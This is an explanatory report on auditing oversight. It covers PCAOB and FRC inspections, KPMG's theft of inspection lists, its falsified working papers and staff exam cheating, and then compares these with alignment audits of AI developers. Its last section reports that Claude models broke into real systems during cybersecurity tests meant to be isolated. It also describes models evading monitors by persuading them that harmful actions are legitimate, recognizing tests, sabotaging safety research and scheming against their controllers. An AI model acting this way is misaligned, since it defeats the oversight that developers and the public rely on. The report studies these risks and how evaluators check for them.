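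The fear may be reasonable. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) propose that outside reviewers use an "effort heuristic", meaning they judge work to be better when it took more effort. Suppose one auditor's software compares all 50,000 of a company's sales with its bank receipts in ten minutes, while another auditor spends a week checking 60 sales by hand. A reviewer using this heuristic would prefer the manual check, even if the software gave better evidence.

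Inspectors are probably not the only reason auditors are cautious. In the experiments on an audit judgment rule, auditors with more protection from second-guessing became less willing to innovate. Inspectors who want auditors to use better methods may do more good by saying which ones they accept than by promising not to object.

### Auditors who leave

Some auditors in Westermann and colleagues' study thought the stress of inspections, on top of tight budgets, would make it harder for firms to recruit and keep talented people. Moroney, one of the researchers on the Australian study, wondered why anyone would choose to audit public companies under constant criticism when they could do other accounting work without it.

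Audit firms have had trouble keeping staff. Beginning in September 2023, PCAOB researchers interviewed 15 audit practice leaders and 141 partners in charge of audits at the six largest American firms. At every firm, some interviewees said a lack of staff had contributed to deficiencies or was a concern, according to CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024).

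They described staff shortages as a cause of bad inspection results, while the critics treat shortages as a consequence of inspections. Both could be true, because an office that loses people would do worse audits, get more findings and put more pressure on those who remain. Khavis and Szerwo studied 412 offices of 20 large American firms and linked high staff turnover to more expensive and lower-quality audits, according to the University at Buffalo's *High turnover leads to more expensive, lower quality audits*. But they did not test whether inspections had caused the turnover.

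Nobody has shown that inspections cause more auditors to leave. A good test would compare departures from teams the PCAOB inspected at random with departures from similar teams it did not inspect. Researchers would also have to look at who left, because inspections are partly meant to remove weak auditors.

### Penalties before persuasion

How a regulator treats auditors may affect how defensive they become. According to responsive regulation, a theory of enforcement, a regulator should begin with persuasion and turn to heavier penalties only when persuasion fails. A regulator that starts with penalties risks creating a culture of resentment, in which people do only what the rules require.

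*A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB’s Relationship With the Audit Profession* (Ege, Knechel and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to the PCAOB's early years, when large firms openly disputed findings in the response letters attached to their inspection reports. Firms that wrote more negative letters were more likely to have later inspection findings that led to a restatement, and the PCAOB was more likely to publish its criticisms of their quality control.

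The researchers then interviewed eight inspectors and six partners who had dealt with one another in those years. They found that the PCAOB had treated public disagreement as a sign of noncompliance, considered it in later inspections and increased the penalties, without trying persuasion first. The firms stopped disagreeing in public but may have come to resent the PCAOB.

The firms that argued most with inspectors may have done worse audits, or inspectors may have punished them for arguing. The restatements support the first explanation, because a company normally corrects its accounts only if they were wrong. However, inspectors would also have found more errors if they had searched those firms' files harder.

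Either way, firms learned that arguing was unwise. This is a particular problem for judgments on which reasonable people can differ. Adams, the invented auditor who had solid evidence for 6% growth, might accept a doubtful finding to avoid trouble and insist on more paperwork the next year.

Australia's recent experience shows that a softer approach doesn't guarantee better oversight. ASIC reviewed only 15 audits in 2022–23, compared with 45 in the previous two years, and its former chief accountant warned that some people could see this as a response to auditors' "inappropriate criticism" (Starling Insights, *Australia's ASIC faces criticism over audit supervision*). The Australian Treasury consulted on audit regulation in 2024 and concluded that oversight was inadequate and that people did not see ASIC's enforcement as a strong deterrent (Accounting Times, *Treasury documents reveal mixed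 views on audit regulation in PwC aftermath*, 2026).

### Judging the process or the outcome

A regulator can hold auditors to account for how they reached a conclusion or for whether it turned out to be right. PCAOB inspectors mostly examine the process. Auditors also have to answer for outcomes when there are lawsuits or restatements.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it is most likely to improve people's thinking when they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know which answer their audience prefers. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reasoned. People who know which answer the audience prefers tend to give it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look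 for ways to justify what they did.

PCAOB inspections meet some of these conditions. Auditors know from the start that inspectors may read the file, and inspectors examine the reasoning and evidence in it. But auditors can learn from past findings what inspectors want and supply it without much thought. Many also doubt that inspectors are well informed. Some of the Australian partners thought ASIC's inspectors did not understand the complexities of real audits.

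The research therefore predicts that process accountability will improve auditors' thinking if inspectors question their reasons, and produce more paperwork if inspectors only count steps. This fits what Aobdia and Petacchi found about effective and weak inspection programs. The research also suggests that inspectors should vary their questions so that auditors can't prepare a standard answer.

Outcome accountability would solve some of these problems. Auditors could use whatever method they thought best, and paperwork would not excuse a wrong opinion. But they would often be blamed for bad luck. In the earlier example of 1,000 audits, a regulator that punished auditors only when serious errors came to light would punish 38 careful auditors and ten careless ones, and miss the other 40 careless ones.

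The research also predicts that people who are held accountable only for outcomes will become more committed to their earlier decisions. An auditor who approved a doubtful estimate last year would then have a reason to approve it again, because rejecting it would mean admitting a mistake.

Regulators could also reward excellent audits rather than only penalize poor ones, as Peecher, Solomon and Trotman suggested in 2013. Bhaskar thinks this might reduce auditors' anxiety. British inspectors already do something like it when they grade an audit as "good". In the United States, the best an auditor can hope for is that the published report doesn't mention the audit, so an auditor who reasoned unusually well gets the same result as one who did just enough to pass.

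## What can undermine the inspectors?

Inspectors learn about an audit mainly from records that the audit firm wrote and keeps. Staff at KPMG, one of the Big Four, exploited this in the United States and Britain. Inspectors also depend on whoever appoints their leaders and sets their budget, and since 2025 the SEC has changed the PCAOB's leaders and budget.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

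In 2014, KPMG failed 54% of its PCAOB inspections. KPMG partner Thomas Whittle later described a meeting with the board that December as "sort of a punch in the gut". The watchdog group POGO's investigation, *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, uses trial testimony to describe what the firm did next.

KPMG set out to hire people from the PCAOB. In spring 2015 it recruited Brian Sweet, one of the inspectors assigned to KPMG, and more than doubled his pay, to $525,000. Sweet brought confidential records on a hard drive. He testified that on his second day David Middendorf, the head of KPMG's national office, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. By the end of the week, Whittle had the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year.

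The PCAOB keeps its selections secret until shortly before an inspection so that a firm can't improve the files first. *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) describes trial evidence that KPMG staff got around this secrecy in 2016. Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, passed some of that year's selections to Cynthia Holder, a former inspector who had moved to KPMG. The firm had finished these audits but was still within the 45 days then allowed for changing the files without flagging the changes. A small group secretly reviewed the files again and gave other partners a false explanation. They strengthened the working papers and sometimes did audit work that the original team had skipped.

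In one file, the reviewers found problems so serious that KPMG changed its conclusion, so the scheme corrected at least one bad audit. The re-reviewed audits generally did much better in the inspections, and KPMG told the PCAOB that its internal quality control was the reason. Whittle worried that the deficiencies would return if the firm had no list the next year.

Secrecy matters because a firm that knows which audits will be inspected can repair them beforehand. Suppose a firm audits 1,800 companies, 30% of its audits are deficient, and inspectors choose 60 at random. They would expect to find 18 deficient audits. If the firm sees the list first and repairs 15 of those 18, inspectors will find deficiencies in 5% of the audits they inspect, even though 525 of the firm's audits are still deficient.

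The scheme collapsed in early 2017. Wada, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion, sent Holder his résumé and gave her the full list for that year, calling it the "grocery list". A KPMG partner learned that her own audit was on the list and reported the matter.

### What the courts decided

A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Four others, including Sweet, Whittle and Holder, pleaded guilty. But wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not property. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the government then conceded it had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either, and asked to drop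 the case.

The government dismissed the charges against Middendorf and Wada. By March 2024 the trial court had also thrown out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months.

KPMG admitted the facts, which the courts did not reject, and paid a $50 million penalty, the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC also barred Whittle and another former KPMG partner, David Britt, indefinitely from practicing before it as accountants, Compliance Week reports. Regulators can therefore still punish the firm and end a career, but prosecutors would need a different legal theory to send someone to prison for leaking an inspection list.

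### False papers for British inspectors

The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) describes how KPMG's British staff made up documents and misled inspectors who were reviewing the audits of Carillion's accounts for 2016 and Regenersis's accounts for the year to June 2014.

For Regenersis, two of the staff helped create a working paper on goodwill that falsely described work as part of the audit. For Carillion, staff wrote minutes of year-end meetings and a paper on how the auditors had chosen which construction contracts to test. They presented all these documents to the inspectors as records from the time of the audit.

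An independent tribunal fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million because the firm had reported the misconduct, cooperated and admitted liability. It excluded four people from the accountants' professional body for seven to ten years. A fifth, who had followed an instruction to create false minutes without questioning it, received a severe reprimand. KPMG also had to appoint an independent reviewer to examine how it deals with inspectors.

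The charges did not concern the quality of either audit, and the FRC treated the quality of Carillion's audit as a separate matter. Baker, the invented auditor whose file says only that a growth rate "appears reasonable", could be tempted to do the same, because a dishonest auditor can escape a finding by writing the reasons later and pretending they were written during the audit. The tribunal warned that misleading inspectors "may deprive the AQR [the FRC's term for an inspection] of any useful result".

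In both countries the truth came from inside KPMG. An inspector who only reads the file would struggle to tell a genuine record from one written last week, and in the international survey many inspectors suspected that auditors "fix" files. Inspectors could ask for the computer logs that show when each document was created, but the firm usually controls those as well. A firm could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file on the day it closes, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This would expose later changes cheaply, but it would not catch a false paper added before the file closed.

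### Cheating on exams

Audit staff have also cheated on the tests that are supposed to show they know the rules. At KPMG in the United States, some of the tests were part of training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures. Some staff lowered the pass mark and passed with less than 25% of the answers right. EY paid a $100 million penalty in 2022 for cheating by its employees. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) calls this the agency's largest penalty against an audit firm. EY had told investigators it had no current problem with cheating, although it had already heard of a possible case.

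KPMG's Dutch firm told the PCAOB that it had known nothing about cheating until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022. The PCAOB (2024) found that members of the two boards that reviewed those statements had themselves shared answers, and it fined the firm $25 million, the largest fine the PCAOB had ever imposed. The PCAOB (2025) reported that the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY paid a total of $8.5 million for similar cheating.

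An inspector checking a firm's quality control could easily take a list of passed tests as good evidence of training, but these lists did not show who knew the material. The problem becomes more serious as the PCAOB moves towards inspecting firms' systems first, because much of the evidence about a system is records like these.

### When inspectors and auditors swap jobs

POGO searched LinkedIn in November 2019 and found more than 340 PCAOB employees, over 40% of the staff, who had worked for a Big Four firm. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to a Big Four firm. Half of the current employees who had moved directly in either direction had a gap of two months or less between the jobs.

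Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, tested what firms gain from hiring former PCAOB staff. Firms hired more of them after bad inspection reports, and those that hired more had fewer deficiencies later. But the researchers found no significant link between the number hired and better audits. They concluded that former staff know how to perform and document an audit to inspectors' satisfaction, which does not necessarily make the client's accounts more reliable.

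UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* gives details from an earlier version of the study, which covered 104 people and 2,361 inspected audits. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection, instead of nine, hired roughly one more person from the PCAOB over the next 18 months, double the usual number. Results improved mostly in the year after the hiring. A stolen list would have helped immediately, so most of the new staff were probably passing on what they had learned rather than secrets. Firms that hired from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose staff know accounting rules but not inspections, had no such improvement.

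Another study is more favorable to the revolving door. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve quality audits* (2024) reports that Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex found fewer restatements among clients of firms that hired former PCAOB staff. Other measures of audit quality also improved among clients more likely to misstate their accounts. The researchers think former staff are good at recognizing risky clients because they have seen many firms' methods. However, firms hire from the PCAOB when they are already under pressure to improve, so some of the benefit may come from other changes they made at the same time. Both studies indicate that the hires matter, but it remains uncertain whether investors benefit as much as the firms do.

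The prospect of a job can also affect inspectors before they leave. Sweet testified that one inspector sent him a résumé and then went easy on KPMG. Holder, while still at the PCAOB, asked Sweet whether she should write up a possible problem in a KPMG audit. He advised her not to, and she agreed. But firms hire more inspectors after harsh reports, so an inspector can improve his prospects by being strict.

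Requiring inspectors to wait before joining a firm they have inspected would remove the worst temptation. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day, because his knowledge would go out of date. A year's wait would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless. It would not have stopped Wada, who leaked the lists while he was still at the PCAOB and hoping for a job.

If nobody moved between audit firms and the regulator, inspectors would lose touch with how firms now work. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the PCAOB's board, says few senior staff leave voluntarily, which preserves experience but leaves fewer openings for people with "current expertise" (quoted in Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*). An inspector who left practice before auditors used software to test whole ledgers may not know what good evidence from that software looks like.

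*Chairman Logothetis Statement on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* describes a fellowship the board has started for auditors with recent experience. Maex recommends a similar SEC program as a model because it admits accountants for a limited time under fixed rules. If the fellows then return to audit firms, the board will have to keep them away from inspection plans.

### A new board with less money

In 2025, Congress considered abolishing the PCAOB. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *PCAOB Leadership Changes Highlight Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that negotiators discussed the measure as part of the budget law known as the "One Big Beautiful Bill", then pulled it.

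The board survived, but the SEC replaced most of its members. After the board's chair resigned at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, the SEC named four new members in January 2026 and kept only George Botic. Logothetis, the new chairman, is a retired EY partner. Mark Calabria came from the White House budget office, Kyle Hauptman had led the federal regulator of credit unions, and Steven Laughton had advised a previous board member. Hauptman did not take office until August, according to *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026).

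The SEC also pressed the board to cut its members' pay. The chair's salary fell by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42%, from $546,891 to about $317,000. Atkins said this brought their pay closer to "the ethos of public service". Goelzer thought lower pay might usefully deter people who mainly wanted the money, but could also make it hard for some well-qualified people to accept the job. He was more worried about cuts to senior staff pay, which he expected to increase turnover.

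The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. In his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), SEC chairman Atkins called it a first step towards "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". He also argued that the fee funding the board works like a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

PCAOB board members disagreed about the cut to the 2026 budget. In the *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*, one member pointed out that the budget was only 3.7% below what the board expected to spend in 2025, and said the aim was to save money without harming investors. In the *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, another complained that the plan was still "business as usual".

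The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, the budget will have fallen by about 12% in two years.

Logothetis wants to modernize inspections and protect investors without burdening markets more than the public interest requires. The board's new strategy directs enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This should save money, but an auditor like Chen might escape punishment if a doubtful forecast happened to come true.

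Critics fear that the pressure on audit firms will weaken. Prompted by the disputed 2025 inspection results, Kramer asks on the CLS Blue Sky Blog whether relaxed oversight could undo decades of improvement. Ho expects the PCAOB's new leaders to reflect the profession's views more than their predecessors did. In June 2026 they proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

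In August the board said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Investors still have an advisory group, and the board was seeking new members for it in October, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Seeks Nominations for Two Advisory Groups* (2026). But an outside group that meets occasionally is easier to ignore than an internal office. Logothetis has acknowledged complaints that the board did not always consider its advisory groups' recommendations, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis and PCAOB Board Member Botic Emphasize PCAOB Stakeholder Engagement* (2026).

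It is too early to tell whether inspections have become weaker, and a smaller budget alone does not prove it. The board's frequent changes of direction are a problem either way. In November 2024 the previous board adopted two rules on what firms must report, then withdrew them less than three months later. Goelzer says that after the Supreme Court made board members removable at will in 2010, it became customary to replace the board when political control of the SEC changes. An auditor deciding how much evidence to gather may therefore wonder which board's inspectors will review the work.

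### Britain drops its plan for a stronger regulator

Sir John Kingman reviewed the FRC for the British government in 2018 and called it "a rather ramshackle house". He recommended a new body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, with powers set out in law. The Conservative government accepted the idea in 2019, and the Labour government promised a bill in 2024.

In January 2026 the government abandoned its audit reform legislation. McDougall (2026), in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, gave three reasons: the government wanted to promote growth and reduce the burden on business, audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion collapsed, and Parliament had little time. The minister still intends to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" at some point.

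Gill, in *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, accepts that the FRC has improved but argues that it cannot give itself the powers it lacks. Nearly 40% of its income comes from voluntary contributions by those it regulates. It can punish company directors only if they are accountants, so after a scandal it might discipline the finance chief but not the chief executive. Gill also points out that the government had said the new regulator would help growth by increasing investors' trust in British accounts. Even the accountants' professional body, the ICAEW (2026), was disappointed and wanted the FRC to have "all the tools it needs".

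### Designs that protect an inspector

A compulsory levy is inspectors' best protection against the firms they inspect. Audit firms cannot withhold the PCAOB's levy, which is $306 million for 2026 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*), whereas the FRC's voluntary contributors could at least threaten to stop paying. But the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year, so the levy gives the board little protection from politicians. A budget set for several years would protect it better, though a wasteful board would then be harder to correct.

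Fixed terms have protected the PCAOB's members very little, because the SEC can dismiss them before their terms end. Parker Poe's *SEC installs new chair and board members* (2026) describes terms that end in different years, which should prevent one administration from replacing everyone at once if members serve their full terms.

Publication requirements have held up better. The law requires the board to inspect the largest firms every year and publish a report on each, so a lenient board could not stop inspecting or reporting. But it could still drop findings before publication. If the board also had to publish how many findings it removed from each draft, outsiders could check for unusual leniency without learning any company's name.

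Outside review now works mostly in the firms' favor, because an audit firm can ask the SEC to review a finding it dislikes, while investors have no way to request a review of a finding that the board dropped. An independent team could correct this by re-inspecting a random sample of the board's files each year and reporting how often it agreed with the inspectors. Aobdia's study of the board's confidential records is a partial precedent. The team would detect inspectors who had become too lenient or too harsh, but it would read the same files they did, so it could miss the kind of forgery that deceived the FRC.

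## How are AI alignment audits done now, and who checks the auditors?

A few outside organizations now examine AI developers' models and records, question their staff, and publish their conclusions. The developer writes a report on the risks of its own models and an outside evaluator reviews it, much as a company's managers prepare its accounts and an outside firm audits them. But no public body appears to inspect evaluators' work the way the PCAOB inspects the work of audit firms.

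### What an alignment auditor examines

Many alignment audits look for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research tests models for this behavior. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on whether a model tries to subvert the people and systems that control it, and lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence. An auditor would look for different evidence on each claim.

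| Developer's claim | Evidence an auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, records of changes to the training, and versions of the model saved along the way |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The developer's test results and the auditor's own tests |
| The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally | Logs of internal use and behavior that monitoring systems flagged |
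| Someone would detect reasoning about subversion | The model's written reasoning and the systems that monitor it |

Some auditors also study a model's internal calculations for signs that don't appear in its answers, and they question staff. For a 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the nonprofit evaluator METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

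Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because the danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

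### Where judgment enters

An auditor first has to decide where to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss incidents. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. While later gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth.

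Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An auditor would have to judge whether the first scan looked for the right signs, and how far to trust a Claude model's review of other Claude models.

The auditor must also decide how much evidence is enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. Another auditor might have given less weight to the lack of reports, which is fairly weak evidence because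 a company might not announce such automation.

The hardest judgment is whether good behavior in tests will carry over to real use. If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without sabotaging anything, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would sabotage fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks. Over a million tasks, it could still commit up to about 3,000 acts of sabotage. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real work and the model can't tell the two apart.

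Financial auditors have decades of standards to guide their judgments. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that alignment auditors have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can use it to develop standards.

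### One review in detail

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) consists largely of judgments about likelihood. One of its main claims is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The report supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and Anthropic's alignment tests. From each argument alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

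To decide whether four moderate arguments add up to a strong one, the auditor has to judge how independent they are. Suppose hidden misalignment was as likely as not to begin with, and each argument cuts the odds by two-thirds. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 1%. But if all four relied on tests that a misaligned model could fool in the same way, they might be worth no more than one argument, which would leave the chance at 25%.

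Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low on July 15, 2026. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. 春夏冬 (2026) summarizes their findings in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

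Part of the reviewers' reasoning was factual, and anyone with the same records could check it. Anthropic had used a test of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. The test left out some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models later used such tactics in real incidents. The reviewers' three main conclusions were judgments: that the risk was low, that the models' limited ability was the main reason it was low, and that the methods might have missed a high risk.

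Like PCAOB inspectors, METR's reviewers criticized the reasoning without claiming that the conclusion was wrong.

Outsiders can check only part of the review because it relied partly on a private version of the Risk Report, which included examples of worrying behavior and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After seeing these examples, the reviewers thought two ways for models to sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld.

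The reviewers still had limited access. They based their review, which they called "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and no conclusion changed during its prepublication check.

METR had more data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Careful auditors could have disagreed about whether the models had crossed it.

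### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, listed four participating organizations: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals.

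Six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬. OpenAI agrees the scope of each project separately. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests and says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

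| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal information, except a few categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models and records; Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
| Payment | The two are discussing a trial that evaluators would fund themselves | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
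| Redaction | Only in agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable (Apollo's terms) |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. 春夏冬's account of Anthropic's terms mentions no such period. The PCAOB gives audit firms 12 months to fix weaknesses in their quality control before it publishes them, so a delay is not unreasonable in itself. But an AI developer may release several new models in that time, and a finding about an old one may no longer be useful.

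The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend, because some of the most serious risks arise before release. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, but not to the public.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Evaluators at both companies have some right of this kind, which at least lets readers know that evidence is missing.

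Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program but argues that it breaks chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree that the program falls far short.

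Both companies choose their evaluators, just as most audit firms chose their reviewers under peer review. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. Unlike a PCAOB inspector, an alignment evaluator sees only what the developer has agreed to show.

### How much assurance, and under what conditions?

A financial auditor offers one level of confidence, called reasonable assurance. Alignment reviews range from a few weeks with a finished model to months inside a company, so readers need to know which kind they are relying on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

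At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely on the company's word less and examine the whole organization. Level 1 matches the best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach level 2, where auditors need more private information and depend less on the company's claims. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

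METR's new access at Anthropic seems closer to level 2 than the access it had for its October review of the misalignment section was. None of the current arrangements is close to level 4, because the developer still controls the records.

The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, because a developer can alter a model within days of the audit. This rule matters less for financial audits, since last year's accounts stay the same.

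The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, publishes a separate standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. Readers can use such a disclosure to discount a conclusion that an evaluator reached with poor access, but not to judge whether the evaluator used its access well.

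AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators can still charge an ordinary fee under these conditions, so they could hesitate to criticize a developer that might not hire them again, as an auditor may hesitate to upset a client. Anthropic's own definition of independence is stricter on this point and rules out financial dependence. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't yet exist.

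### What the law requires

Most of the relevant law applies to developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks, but the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

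The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Under the Act, national authorities supervise the "notified bodies" that certify certain high-risk AI systems, and can withdraw their status. This oversight doesn't cover evaluators such as METR when they review a general-purpose model for alignment.

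At the US federal level, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic, a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. The draft would have overridden much state law, possibly including disclosure rules like California's.

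None of the enacted laws gives an official the power to read an alignment evaluator's files or to fine the evaluator for careless work. Brundage and colleagues want a body modeled on the PCAOB to hold AI auditors to account.

### The checks that exist now

Publication is the main check on auditors. METR explains its reasoning in public, and with its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) also published an appendix describing its process and how two versions of the review differed. Other researchers can find weak arguments in such documents, but they can't tell whether METR overlooked something in the private evidence, where an inspector would find most of an auditor's mistakes.

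A bad evaluator might also lose its reputation. But if a careless evaluator approves a safe model, nothing goes wrong and nobody notices, as with a careless audit of honest accounts. Reputation also works poorly when evaluators and developers know each other well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR. METR has criticized Anthropic's methods, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but outsiders can't know whether it would have been harsher without them.

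Contracts bind evaluators too, but they mainly protect the developer. METR's team at Anthropic works under an enforceable agreement and must not share what it learns with the rest of METR. If the team leaked a trade secret, Anthropic could presumably sue. The public has no contract with METR and could not sue under this agreement over a careless review. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has at the company.

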